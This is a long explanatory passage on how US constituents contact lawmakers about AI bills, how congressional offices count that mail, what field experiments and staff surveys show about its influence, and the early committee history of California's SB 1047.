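# Constituent calls, public comments and petitions on AI legislation

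## How citizens contact lawmakers and how the contacts are counted

Constituent contact is any call, message, letter or visit to an elected official from someone the official represents. It has become a regular part of the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. Since 2024, advocacy groups and industry have asked the public to call, write, comment and sign petitions about AI bills. These include SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

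The groups that run these campaigns usually publish a total afterwards, and often no other count exists. A total of 10,000 messages could come from 10,000 people or from 3,000. Some senders may live outside the official's district, and the office may have recorded a message's topic but not the sender's position. The total also doesn't show whether the messages could have affected a vote, an amendment or a governor's signature, or only added a line to an office's weekly mail summary. Field experiments and staff surveys give some evidence on whether contact changes votes, but any claim about influence requires first knowing how much contact an office received.

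Most Americans do not contact their member of Congress in a given year. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Neblo (2025) reported a survey of 1,001 US adults conducted from August to October 2025. About 22 percent said they had contacted their member in the past year, but people overstate their civic activity in surveys, so Neblo put the true rate at about one in seven. Graduates were more likely to report contact, and Democrats (25 percent) were somewhat more likely to than Republicans (19 percent). Among people who had not made contact, more than 40 percent believed that members do not care about their concerns, and more than 47 percent found it too difficult or time-consuming. The people who write about an AI bill are therefore not a representative sample of their district, and not writing is only weak evidence that someone has no view.

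### The channels

A visit is a meeting with the official or, more commonly, with staff. It takes the most effort and is the least common form of contact. A phone call takes a minute or two, and an intern or junior staff member usually answers it. In a patch-through call, a campaign phones a citizen, describes the bill and connects the citizen to the lawmaker's office. The caller is a real constituent, but the campaign chooses when the call happens and often suggests what to say.

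Lawmakers' offices receive far fewer calls than emails. James Pollack told Marketplace (2015) that in its busiest weeks, one congressional office received 2,000 to 4,000 emails and 80 to 150 calls, which was more calls than staff could answer. On those numbers, 100 extra calls in a week would roughly double the office's phone traffic, while 100 extra emails would increase its email by at most 5%. The figures are one person's memory of one office more than a decade ago, but they help explain why campaigns pay for patch-through calls when email is nearly free.

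Written messages are either personalised messages or form messages, and organisers' totals often combine the two. A personalised message is one the sender wrote or substantially changed. A form message is a pre-written text that a supporter sends after adding a name and address. Most of the mail consists of form messages. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a research summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 66 percent as a lower bound for their share and 90 percent as a possible upper figure. Both figures should be treated as rough, since the lower bound is an average of staff members' estimates.

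The U.S. House of Representatives has a separate delivery route for mass messages. According to its *Communicating with Congress* page, software vendors that serve advocacy groups send these messages through the service in a fixed format, so offices can easily identify them. Individuals write through members' own contact pages, and the House keeps the two routes apart so that campaigns do not overwhelm individual mail. If a supporter rewrites the suggested text in an advocacy group's web tool, the message presumably still goes through the campaign route.

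A petition's organiser may deliver it to each lawmaker with the signers' names sorted by district, provide only a national total, or publish it without delivering it. Congressional offices have no standard way of handling petitions either. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises these offices, lists petitions among the kinds of mail for which each office must set its own policy.

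The remaining two channels are formal and leave a public record. California's legislature accepts letters for or against a particular bill, called position letters, and committee staff list the organisations on each side in their published analysis. Each organisation takes up one line, whether it is a trade association with hundreds of member companies or a nonprofit with a staff of five. Once a bill has passed, the same groups write to the governor to ask for a signature or a veto.

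A public comment is a written response to a government body's formal request for views. Federal agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant points. They post the comments in a docket, an online file that anyone can read and count. Agencies also issue looser requests for information, but they don't have to respond to the comments they receive on those.

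Congress has no such docket for bills. A House modernisation programme has recommended studying two platforms, one for public feedback on pending legislation and one for submitting comments and evidence to committees. In December 2025, Noveck was still proposing small pilots of both in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. In Brazil, by contrast, Noveck reports that citizens used an official portal to submit 69,000 questions for 440 Senate committee hearings in 2024. Americans with a view on a federal AI bill have to write to individual offices, and how those offices handle the messages is mostly not public.

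### One message inside a congressional office

When a resident of Ohio emails their representative to ask for a vote against a bill that would override state AI laws, the office first checks the address. Most members answer only mail from their own district or state, according to the Congressional Management Foundation, so the same email from Oregon would probably get no reply. Staff then separate opinions on policy from tour bookings, meeting requests and requests for help with a federal agency. Junior staff and interns do nearly all of this work.

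Next, someone logs the message in the office's correspondence software and gives it an issue code, such as "technology" or "AI". The best evidence on this step comes from Abernathy's *Managing constituent correspondence*, which surveyed 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Practice varied widely, and one representative told Abernathy "there are 435 different ways it's done". Of the offices surveyed, 95 percent recorded every letter and email, because the software does it automatically. Calls need manual entry, and 79 percent of offices recorded them. Only 9 percent logged Facebook messages and 6 percent logged messages on Twitter.

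In Abernathy's sample, 89 percent of offices tagged a message's issue, but only 65 percent noted the sender's position. About a third of offices would therefore have logged the Ohio resident's email as a contact about AI without recording which side the sender took.

To reply, a legislative correspondent, a junior aide who drafts letters, looks for an existing response on the topic and sends it if there is one. If there is none, the office has to write one, and the legislative director or chief of staff almost always has to approve it. *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* cites a survey in which 42 percent of members approved new responses themselves, while 28 percent approved the reuse of old ones. This suggests that the first few messages on an unfamiliar AI bill get more senior attention than later ones, because the office has to decide what the member thinks.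 LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* gives a gloomier account of the whole routine, in which staff spend time tracking sentiment and sending timely form replies.

Finally, staff summarise the mail for their colleagues. About 92 percent of offices produce a mail report, two-thirds of them weekly. The chief of staff receives it in 78 percent of offices and the member in 50 percent. Abernathy found that 34 percent of offices listed every issue in the report, 49 percent only the top issues by volume, and 17 percent no issues. Only nine offices said they separated contacts for and against. If 300 people write in favour of an AI bill and 300 write against it, many of these reports would show 600 contacts about AI.

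A quarter of offices quoted constituents in the report, and one common reason was that staff found a message unique, interesting or important. This gives personalised messages a chance of being quoted. Form messages can be quoted too, but usually as examples of a large batch.

All of these office figures are over ten years old and cover only the House. By December 2025, 150 offices had licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the rest were due to follow in January, but the basic work seems to have changed little. Testifying as head of the House's in-house software team, Ward (2025) said in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that each office was still analysing trends in its mail manually and separately.

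### Why the totals disagree

Organisers count what leaves their own systems, and offices count what they log. The two numbers can differ several-fold without anyone being dishonest.

The largest gap in the counts comes from counting messages rather than people. A supporter who fills in one web form often sends three messages, one to a representative and one to each of two senators. If 10,000 supporters do this, the organiser can truthfully report 30,000 messages. If they all respond to two more alerts that year, the total reaches 90,000 messages from the same 10,000 people.

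Coalitions can cause the same supporters to be counted more than once. When several groups promote the same petition, each may cite the full number of signatures, and people who belong to two groups may sign two similar petitions. Three groups that each report 20,000 supporters could together represent anywhere from 20,000 to 60,000 people, and nobody can tell how many without comparing the lists.

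Petition totals shrink further when only a lawmaker's own constituents are counted. A signer in another country has no member of Congress, and a senator who answers only home-state mail gives little weight to a signer from another state. An organiser who collected only names and email addresses cannot sort the petition by district. A campaign's call total may count calls attempted, calls connected or voicemails left, and about one in five of the offices in Abernathy's survey did not log calls. None of these totals proves that a real person was behind each message, and some campaigns have submitted fabricated ones.

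Outsiders can rarely check these counts, because offices seldom publish their tallies and the House has no chamber-wide count by issue. Ward proposed pooling correspondence data across offices. As an illustration, Ward described an aide who opens a request to co-sponsor a bill and immediately sees that 500 constituents have written about the topic. In mid-2026 the House was about to start work on a related data project. An organiser's message total is therefore best read as the most people who could have written, and any one office will have heard from far fewer constituents.

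### How much mail an office receives

A campaign's total means little unless it is compared with the usual volume of mail. A recently cited figure, from Noveck's testimony, is 81 million communications to Congress a year. Divided among 535 voting members, that is about 151,000 per office per year, or 2,900 a week.

The origin of the figure is unclear. Noveck's written testimony describes emails, calls, tour requests, feedback on legislation and pleas for help, but the footnote to the number discusses call centres in New Jersey and cites no source for Congress. In the hearing transcript, Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), Noveck instead says 81 million calls. That would average about 2,900 calls a week per office, some twenty times what Pollack remembers from a very busy week, so it cannot be right if Pollack's memory is even roughly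 accurate. "Communications" is the more plausible unit, and the number is reliable only to an order of magnitude at most.

Other counts cover different things:

- Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy* gives 200,388,993 communications for 2004, by post and internet, to both chambers.
- Congressional Institute (2007) interviewed House staff about their weekly load.
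- David Price, a long-serving congressman from North Carolina, gave an average for calls, emails and letters on policy alone.
- The House CAO's *CAO Semiannual Report January – June 2026*, from the officer who runs the chamber's technology, gives more than 20 million messages through the campaign route in six months.

The table converts them all to a weekly figure per office.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Per office per week |
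|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Management Foundation | 2004 | All post and internet messages | House about 4,800; Senate about 17,500 |
| Congressional Institute | 2007 | All inbound messages, House offices interviewed | 1,000 to 2,000 in most offices |
| *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication* | 2013 | All contacts, offices surveyed | Under 1,000 in 42% of offices; 1,000 to 2,000 in 39%; over 2,000 in 19% |
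| Price | Undated | Policy contacts, House | About 1,600 |
| Noveck | 2025 | All communications, both chambers | About 2,900 |
| House CAO | January to June 2026 | Campaign messages only, House | About 1,750 |

The 2004 count is the outlier, and it may include much email that did not come from constituents. House servers received 182 million messages of all kinds in the first half of 2026, so a count made at the server would greatly overstate constituent mail. The 2026 campaign figure appears the most reliable because the House runs the system that processed the messages. It also fits a rising trend. R Street Institute's *Letter To Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* reports 9 million messages through the same system in 2016 and 28 million about three years later, and the 2026 pace is around 40 million a year.

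Where a campaign's messages go can matter more than how many there are. If 30,000 form messages about an AI bill are spread evenly across the 435 members of the House, each member gets 69, about 4 percent of the campaign mail that an average office receives in a week. If the same 30,000 messages come from the constituents of 20 members of a key committee, each of those members gets 1,500, which is close to a normal week's campaign mail, all on a single subject.

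A petition's national total can be divided among offices in the same way. If 60,000 Americans sign and they are spread evenly over the 50 states, each state has 1,200 signers, who are constituents of both its senators. The average House member has 138 signers in their district. Real signatures follow population more closely, which would give California's senators about 7,000 names and Wyoming's about 100. The names reach those offices only if the organiser collected addresses and delivered the petition state by state.

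## What experiments and staff surveys show about the effect of constituent contact

An accurate count of the messages an office received is not enough to tell whether they changed a vote. A senator who gets 500 calls in favour of a bill and then votes for it may have planned to do so all along, and campaigns tend to direct calls at lawmakers they think they can win. In a field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators supporters will contact. The contacted and uncontacted legislators should then be alike in other ways, so if their votes differ by more than chance would explain, the contact is probably the cause.

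Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, ran the two best-known experiments of this kind, both in state legislatures. One used emails and the other used patch-through calls.

### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

For the email experiment, published in 2009, Bergan worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) reports that Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment or control group. The coalition then used software to ask supporters to email only the treatment group, and Bergan compared the two groups on two pivotal votes. In *Ask the expert* (2023), Bergan put the gain in support at about 20 percentage points.

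Michael Dickens, who later built a cost model on the two experiments, reports in *Writing Your Representatives* that the average legislator received only three emails. The 20-point effect looks less surprising given that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails came from roughly one constituent in a thousand. The same share of a congressional district would be about 760 people.

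The estimate is also imprecise. If Bergan split the 120 legislators evenly and each group was close to evenly divided on the bill, a simple comparison would have a standard error of about 9 points, giving a 95 percent range of about 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party or past votes could narrow that range, but the experiment is too small to distinguish a modest effect from a very large one. In small experiments, only large estimates reach statistical significance, so the published ones tend to be too high.

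It is also unclear who the 120 legislators were. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Hampshire's Smoke-Free Law is…*, 341 members voted on the smoke-free bill in the House alone when it passed, yet Magee writes as if the 120 were the whole legislature. If they were mostly members the coalition thought it could persuade, the 20 points would overstate the effect on other legislators.

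Bergan expected phone calls to work better than emails. The conclusion of the 2009 paper, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), cites polls in which legislators said they paid more attention to calls and visits. Bergan and Richard Cole then tested calls in Michigan in 2011, with a coalition that wanted to require public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. The bill, Matt's Safe School Law, was named for a teenager who had killed himself after severe bullying.

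In the experiment Bergan describes, researchers randomly assigned Michigan's 148 state legislators to a control group with no calls or to a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A political consulting firm then made patch-through calls, phoning constituents of the legislators in the three call groups and connecting willing constituents to their legislators to ask for support for the bill. The actual number of calls differed slightly from the targets.

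Legislators in the call groups were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely than those in the control group to support the bill on the final vote. Bergan and Cole detected no difference in the effect by the legislator's party or gender, or by how competitive the district was.

They also found no sign that more calls had more effect. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators rarely hear from constituents on most issues, so a handful of calls may be enough to tell them that people care. Dickens notes that the 65-call group showed a slightly weaker effect than the other two, although the difference was within chance. The experiment was too small to measure such differences well. If the 148 legislators were spread evenly over the four groups, each group had about 37, and a difference between two groups would have had to exceed roughly 20 points to stand out from chance. The effect may therefore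 have levelled off at 22 calls or fewer, or the extra calls may have added a moderate gain that the experiment could not detect.

Dickens reports that both experiments reached statistical significance. For Michigan, a rough calculation like the one for New Hampshire gives a standard error of at least 8 points, so the 12-point estimate probably reached significance only because the vote was lopsided or the analysis used statistical adjustments. The effect is probably greater than zero, but its size is uncertain.

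Bergan presumes that the effect would be smaller on well-publicised, polarising issues, which is an important caveat for AI legislation. Anti-bullying policy, by contrast, got little media coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Neither experiment tested this presumption, but it seems right, because a legislator who has already heard from party leaders, lobbyists, reporters and hundreds of constituents learns much less from 22 more calls.

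### Experiments with polls and lobbyists

Constituent contact could work by informing legislators about public opinion. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson tested whether such information affects votes. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their district.

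Butler and Nickerson gave legislators poll results showing the views of constituents on both sides, including people who would never write. Many legislators had not known what their districts wanted, and they responded when they found out. This is encouraging for campaigns, but a campaign delivers messages from its own supporters, not a sample of the district. If a district opposes a bill by 60 percent to 40, an accurate poll gives its legislator a reason to oppose the bill, while 50 calls from the 40 percent give a reason to support it.

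Experiments with lobbyists have mostly found smaller effects. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. Only one of the four used meetings, although Dickens and others cite the paper as evidence that meetings with lobbyists don't work.

In that experiment, a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate briefed legislators in person on bills about veterans. The advocate met 22 of the 24 assigned legislators. The outcome was whether legislators cosponsored the bills, or publicly added their names as supporters. The estimated effect on cosponsorship was -1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so a gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

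The other three experiments used emails about higher-education funding, along with postal mail in one case, and counted supportive tweets. The estimated effects were -1.4, -0.9 and zero points. In the first two, the lobbyist asked both groups to tweet but gave only the treatment group an extra page of policy research, so the null results concern the research page. In the third, the lobbyist did not contact the control group, but no legislator in either group tweeted.

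Camp and colleagues also had a nonpartisan legislative staffer give the same veterans' briefings to other legislators, and they conclude that the staffer did have influence. Cosponsorship was 26.7 percent with the staffer's briefings and 16.3 percent in the control group, but two popular bills had by chance gone disproportionately to the staffer. Adjusting for this cut the gain to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. A gain of that size could easily be due to chance, although an earlier experiment with the same staffer did find a clear effect.

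These findings are consistent with the Michigan result, because the lobbyists offered expertise about a policy, while the Michigan callers showed that voters in the district wanted it. Camp and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan (2020) in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. They also describe work by Grose and colleagues (2022), in which taking a legislator's staffer to dinner to lobby them raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but lobbying the same people in the capitol building had no such effect.

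Camp and colleagues give a general reason to doubt large effects, which statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, lobbyists, journalists and constituents all try to move legislators' votes. They cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same vote, so legislators must usually ignore most appeals. A 20-point effect from three emails may be real for one bill in one state, but it can't be typical of the messages legislators receive.

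Observational evidence also suggests that constituents' opinions play a limited role in how legislators vote. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in 10 states with majority opinion in each legislator's district. The votes matched district opinion 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. The legislator's own ideology explained most of the voting, and constituents' opinion came second. Matsusaka found no reliable link between matching the district and facing a competitive election. This is consistent with the lack of a competitiveness effect in Michigan and casts some doubt on the common advice to concentrate on members in close races.

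If ideology matters most, replacing legislators should change more votes than persuading them. In New Hampshire, for example, the state Senate rejected a smoke-free bill by 12 votes to 11. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, voters in the next election replaced three senators who had opposed the bill with three who supported it, and the new Senate passed a smoke-free bill by 17 to 7. The organisation has a reason to stress the replacements because its sister group campaigned in that election, but three changed seats were enough to reverse a one-vote defeat.

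All of the vote experiments took place in state legislatures. Magee describes one field experiment in Congress, by Kalla and Broockman (2016), but it measured access to members, not votes. A grassroots organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, and the researchers randomly varied whether the email described the attendees as local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when the email described the attendees as donors.

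### What congressional staff report

Most of the evidence on how constituent contact affects Congress comes from asking staff. The best-known surveys are by the Congressional Management Foundation. Its *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* reports a survey of 260 staff in late 2010, and its *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) combines nine surveys from 2004 to 2015 with nearly 1,200 responses.

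Staff rate contact from constituents as influential. According to a summary of the 2017 findings posted by Justice Roundtable, a criminal-justice reform coalition, 94 percent of staff said that visits from constituents would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker, and 92 percent said the same of individualised emails. Dickens reads the 2010 survey as showing that staff ranked visits highest, then personalised messages, then lobbyists, then form messages. Most still said form messages had some influence, and it made little difference whether a message came by post, email or phone.

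These percentages are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because "some or a lot" combines a weak answer with a strong one. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a similar figure of 88 percent for personalised emails, but only about a fifth of those staff said the emails had a lot of influence. The question also concerns undecided lawmakers, and on many votes few members are undecided.

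Staff also have a reason to say that constituents matter, since listening to them is part of the job. Dickens makes this objection and adds that, according to lobbyists, lawmakers listen to lobbyists more than to constituents. Lobbyists have their own reason to say so, so neither group's claims are conclusive.

Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* summarises a 2004 study based on 77 interviews with state legislators and staff across 10 states. Interviewees described the public's influence as moderate. They found calls disruptive and preferred emails and letters, but rated calls and visits as having more impact. Form messages annoyed nearly all of them, though some offices still counted these messages equally with personal ones. A constituent's form email also ranked above a personal message from someone outside the district.

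A better test is to vary the messages at random and ask staff how they would respond. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey that did this with 101 senior congressional staff. Each staffer imagined that their office had received 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill under debate. The survey also varied who had written the letters and whether their wording was similar. Staff then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they were to mention the letters to the member, how much the letters would matter in their advice, and how representative of constituents the letters were.

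| Letters received | Likely to mention | Importance in advice | Representative of constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.38 |
| 200 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 2.59 |

Increasing the number of letters from 2 to 20 raised all three ratings. A further increase to 200 made staff somewhat more likely to mention the letters, but the changes in the other two ratings could have been due to chance. The pattern was the same in Michigan, although here staff were only reporting what they would do. With about 35 people per group, the survey could have missed a modest gain.

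Similar wording lowered both the chance of a mention and the letters' importance in advice by about half a point. Staff did not rate similar letters as less representative, so the penalty may reflect how little effort such letters take. The economic reason, according to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, is that a group can now produce 10,000 emails for about the cost of 100. A large number of messages is therefore much weaker evidence than it once was that many people cared enough to make an effort, or that a group spent heavily to find them.

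The survey's response rate was 9.6 percent, so those who answered may be unusually interested in constituent mail. In 18 interviews with the same research team in 2017, senior staff were blunter, saying they paid little attention to online advocacy campaigns. One chief of staff recalled answering a constituent's message and being told that the constituent had never written. The person had apparently forgotten signing a form email.

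LegBranch reports on a study of 26 congressional offices in which staff said that most calls and emails had minimal value for policy, because the senders were often poorly informed, contacted the office at the wrong time or raised subjects the member was not working on. The junior staff who log the messages therefore had little reason to pass them on to policy staff. The study concludes that correspondence helps offices monitor sentiment but rarely influences policy. The Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* cites what seems to be the same study in support of a narrower claim, that identical form emails are losing effect and that relationships with offices work better.

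The interview and survey findings are partly compatible. Staff asked how their office handles mail will describe thousands of form messages that change nothing, while a survey question about what could sway an undecided member directs attention to the rare message that might. Even if almost all contact is ineffective, a few good letters at the right time could still matter. But the interviews rule out the claim that offices have a reliable process for turning mail into members' votes.

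### How tallies can mislead an office

Offices sometimes consult their mail before an important vote. In 2017, Republicans in Congress tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law. The repeal plan was unpopular and divided Republican voters, which left moderate Republicans in a difficult position. One chief of staff told Henderson and colleagues that the office had sorted its messages into those from people who wanted to keep the law, those from people who opposed the bill because it didn't repeal enough, and those from people who supported the bill. Staff estimated from these totals that most constituents who had contacted the office opposed the bill.

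A simple count for and against would have grouped people with opposite goals. This office deliberately separated them, although many of the House offices Abernathy surveyed did not even record which side a sender took. Henderson and colleagues found that comparing support and opposition was very common before a vote or speech on an issue, so offices may do this for major decisions even if they leave it out of their weekly mail reports. The account does not show that the tally changed the member's vote, and the office was also meeting insurers and other interest groups.

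Even a careful tally covers only people who write. The staff knew this, and only about four in ten in the survey experiment thought the letters would be even somewhat representative. But they rarely had better evidence of constituents' views, because offices seldom poll their districts on policy. Henderson and colleagues cite earlier research in which politicians and staff misjudged constituents' opinions even on prominent issues such as health care.

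When an office hears nothing about a bill, staff often call the businesses, unions and other organised groups it would affect. An AI company with an office in the district is an obvious one to call, so its view may reach the member without any campaign. In the experiment, staff rated letters from employees of a large local company as more important to their advice (2.76) than letters from members of a citizens' group (2.24), though the experimental groups were small.

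Legislators' own opinions also affect how they weigh a message. Bergan's *Ask the expert* describes surveys by Butler and Dynes in which state and local policymakers rated an imaginary letter writer as less knowledgeable when the letter opposed their own view. In a study of local officials and the minimum wage by Bergan and two colleagues, officials also gave writers who disagreed with them lower ratings for understanding, sincerity and strength of feeling, and thought them less representative and more likely to have sent a form letter.

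In some versions the writer summarised and cited a study, which led officials to give the writer more credit for understanding the issue. Claiming to have read a lot about it helped less. Neither study measured votes, but both suggest that the same message counts for more with an undecided or sympathetic member than with an opponent.

### Estimating the cost of changing a vote

Dickens's *Writing Your Representatives* uses this evidence to estimate how many messages it would take, on average, to change the outcome of one vote. Dickens has weak to moderate confidence that message campaigns are very cost-effective, and calls none of the evidence strong.

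The model has three main inputs. The first is the effect of a message on a legislator's vote, for which Dickens uses smaller figures than Bergan's 20 and 12 points. The second is the share of votes that would have gone the other way if support had shifted by a given number of points, which Dickens estimates from congressional records. The third is the value of the time volunteers spend writing.

If 22 calls raise one legislator's chance of voting yes by 12 percentage points, each call adds about 0.55 points. Averaged over Michigan's 148 legislators, each call raises the expected share of yes votes by about 0.004 points. (Dickens's outline multiplies by the number of legislators, but a message reaches only one of them, and the published results make sense only with division.) If a one-point shift in the vote share changes the outcome of 1.6 percent of votes, it takes about 17,000 calls to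 change one outcome on average. Dickens's median for Michigan is also 17,000, but it uses a lower effect per message and so presumably a higher share of close votes.

Dickens scales the result up by population for larger places, and also doubles it for Congress because members get more messages per constituent and more lobbying than state legislators.

| Legislature | Messages per changed outcome, median (90% interval) | Cost, median (90% interval) |
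|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 (6,200 to 130,000) | $440,000 ($31,000 to $3.8 million) |
| California | Not given | $3.1 million ($220,000 to $27 million) |
| Congress | 2.2 million (810,000 to 17 million) | $58 million ($4 million to $500 million) |

The intervals are very wide, with the top of the federal range 125 times the bottom. The federal figure also falls from $58 million to $17 million when Dickens averages the expected number of changed outcomes per dollar and then converts the result back into a cost per changed outcome, because the most optimistic scenarios dominate that average.

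Dickens warns that nobody can buy a law by paying for 2.2 million messages. The model is meant for normal-sized campaigns, and under it 19,000 messages would give a 1 percent chance of changing an outcome in Congress. But the formula assigns every message the same value, which conflicts with the Michigan experiment. If 22 calls and 65 calls have the same effect, a call is worth 0.55 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. In New Hampshire, where three emails accompanied a 20-point change, the figure is nearly 7 points per email. The estimated value of a message therefore depends largely on how many were sent. If the effect levels off early, a campaign gains most by getting a few messages to each undecided legislator, and the thousandth message to the same office adds almost nothing.

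The cost estimates also mix two kinds of message. The medians work out to about $26 per message because Dickens assumes that relatively well-paid volunteers write every letter themselves. Dickens acknowledges that the New Hampshire emails were probably form messages, which would take roughly a tenth of the time and might be more or less cost-effective.

Most of the uncertainty comes from extrapolating from state legislatures to Congress. Scaling by population assumes that 760 emails would affect a member of Congress as much as three affect a New Hampshire legislator. But a legislator who represents 3,000 people might read all three emails and know one of the senders, while a congressional office would probably answer the 760 with a form letter and give them at most a line in a weekly mail report. The doubling for Congress is a guess, not based on any experiment. Depending on the issue, the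 true factor could be 1 or 50.

Even the arithmetic of this step is hard to reproduce. The United States has about 34 times Michigan's population, and doubling that gives 68, but the federal figures are about 130 times Michigan's. The model must include another adjustment or be based on a smaller state. A discrepancy of a factor of about two is minor compared with the other uncertainties, but it is a reason not to treat $58 million as precise.

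Changing a vote also doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Dickens moves from changing an outcome to getting a bill passed, but a bill normally needs committee approval, majorities in two chambers and the signature of a governor or president. The experiments didn't test messages to governors. The estimates are most useful as a rough comparison between state legislatures and Congress. By that comparison, contact probably has a much larger effect in the states.

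### Where contact on an AI bill should matter most

The conditions in Michigan are the best guide to where contact on an AI bill could work. Suppose a state senator is considering a bill on how hospitals use AI. Newspapers have ignored it, neither party has taken a position, the senator is undecided, and the office has received only two messages about it. If 20 constituents then call and explain in their own words why they support the bill, the senator learns something new, and staff will probably mention the calls. A reasonable guess is that the calls would raise the chance of a yes vote by several percentage points. The 12-point rise in Michigan is probably optimistic because the study was so small.

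Contact may also have more effect before the final vote. Henderson and colleagues found that constituents' messages can influence which issues members take up, which bills they cosponsor and how they vote on bills that divide the parties internally. Party leaders watch these decisions less closely than floor votes. A campaign that persuades one committee member to propose an amendment could achieve more than one that adds a few votes to a bill that would pass anyway.

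Contact should matter least once party leaders have taken sides on a nationally prominent AI bill. Staff told Henderson and colleagues that the "vast majority of votes" are "no-brainers", because the member's party and past record already determine the vote. A senator voting on such a bill might receive 20,000 form messages, some from other states and many offset by messages from the other side. Neither of Bergan's experiments tested rival campaigns, so the effect of 500 calls for a bill when another 500 oppose it is unknown but probably small.

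The vote margin limits what contact can do, even in good conditions. If supporters contacted every member of a 40-seat state senate and raised each one's chance of voting yes by 12 percentage points, the bill would gain about five votes. That would be enough to pass a bill that was three votes short but not one that was ten short, and a bill passing by 30 votes would have passed without the calls.

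## California's SB 1047 in 2024 and the state bills that followed

SB 1047 drew far more attention than the anti-bullying bill that researchers used to test the effect of phone calls in Michigan. By September 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk, Nancy Pelosi and many Hollywood actors had taken sides, and both camps were urging people to write to the governor. Almost everything known about the number of messages comes from the campaigns themselves.

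Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered only AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. That was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any then existing model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill also included protections for employees who reported dangers and plans for a public computing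 cluster called CalCompute. The final version required "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophes and a yearly outside audit, according to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024).

### Committee hearings, April to July 2024

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped develop it and campaigned for it. For its hearing on April 2, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed 41 organisations in support and nine against. The list for the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on June 18 had 39 in support and 19 against, and two more groups on each side wanted amendments.

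These totals are a poor guide to public opinion. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups and small technology companies, and three were Boston-area groups. The ten new opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, so many of the 19 entries probably come from a single letter. The June list also omitted the Iron Workers' union and Imbue, an AI company, which had both appeared in April and which the sponsors still counted as supporters in September.

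Neither list names an individual, and the published analyses don't show whether any Californians wrote to these committees on their own behalf. Attending in person gave them little more chance to comment. In the transcript of the July 2 hearing, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair allows each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position.

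LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records that SB 1047 passed the Senate 32–1 in May, the Assembly's privacy committee 8–0 and its judiciary committee 9–1. Constituent contact is very unlikely to have decided votes this lopsided, so any influence it had at this early stage would have to show up in the amendments.

The privacy committee's staff explained the June amendments at length, and several of the amendments answered specific complaints from organisations. The Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers could escape the bill's duties only by showing that a model was safe before they trained it, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this made no sense and removed the exemption, so the duties applied to every developer of a covered model. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify, feared that they would have to build a kill switch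 into copies they no longer controlled, so the committee limited the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control. Other amendments made the bill stricter, for instance by requiring outside audits from 2028.

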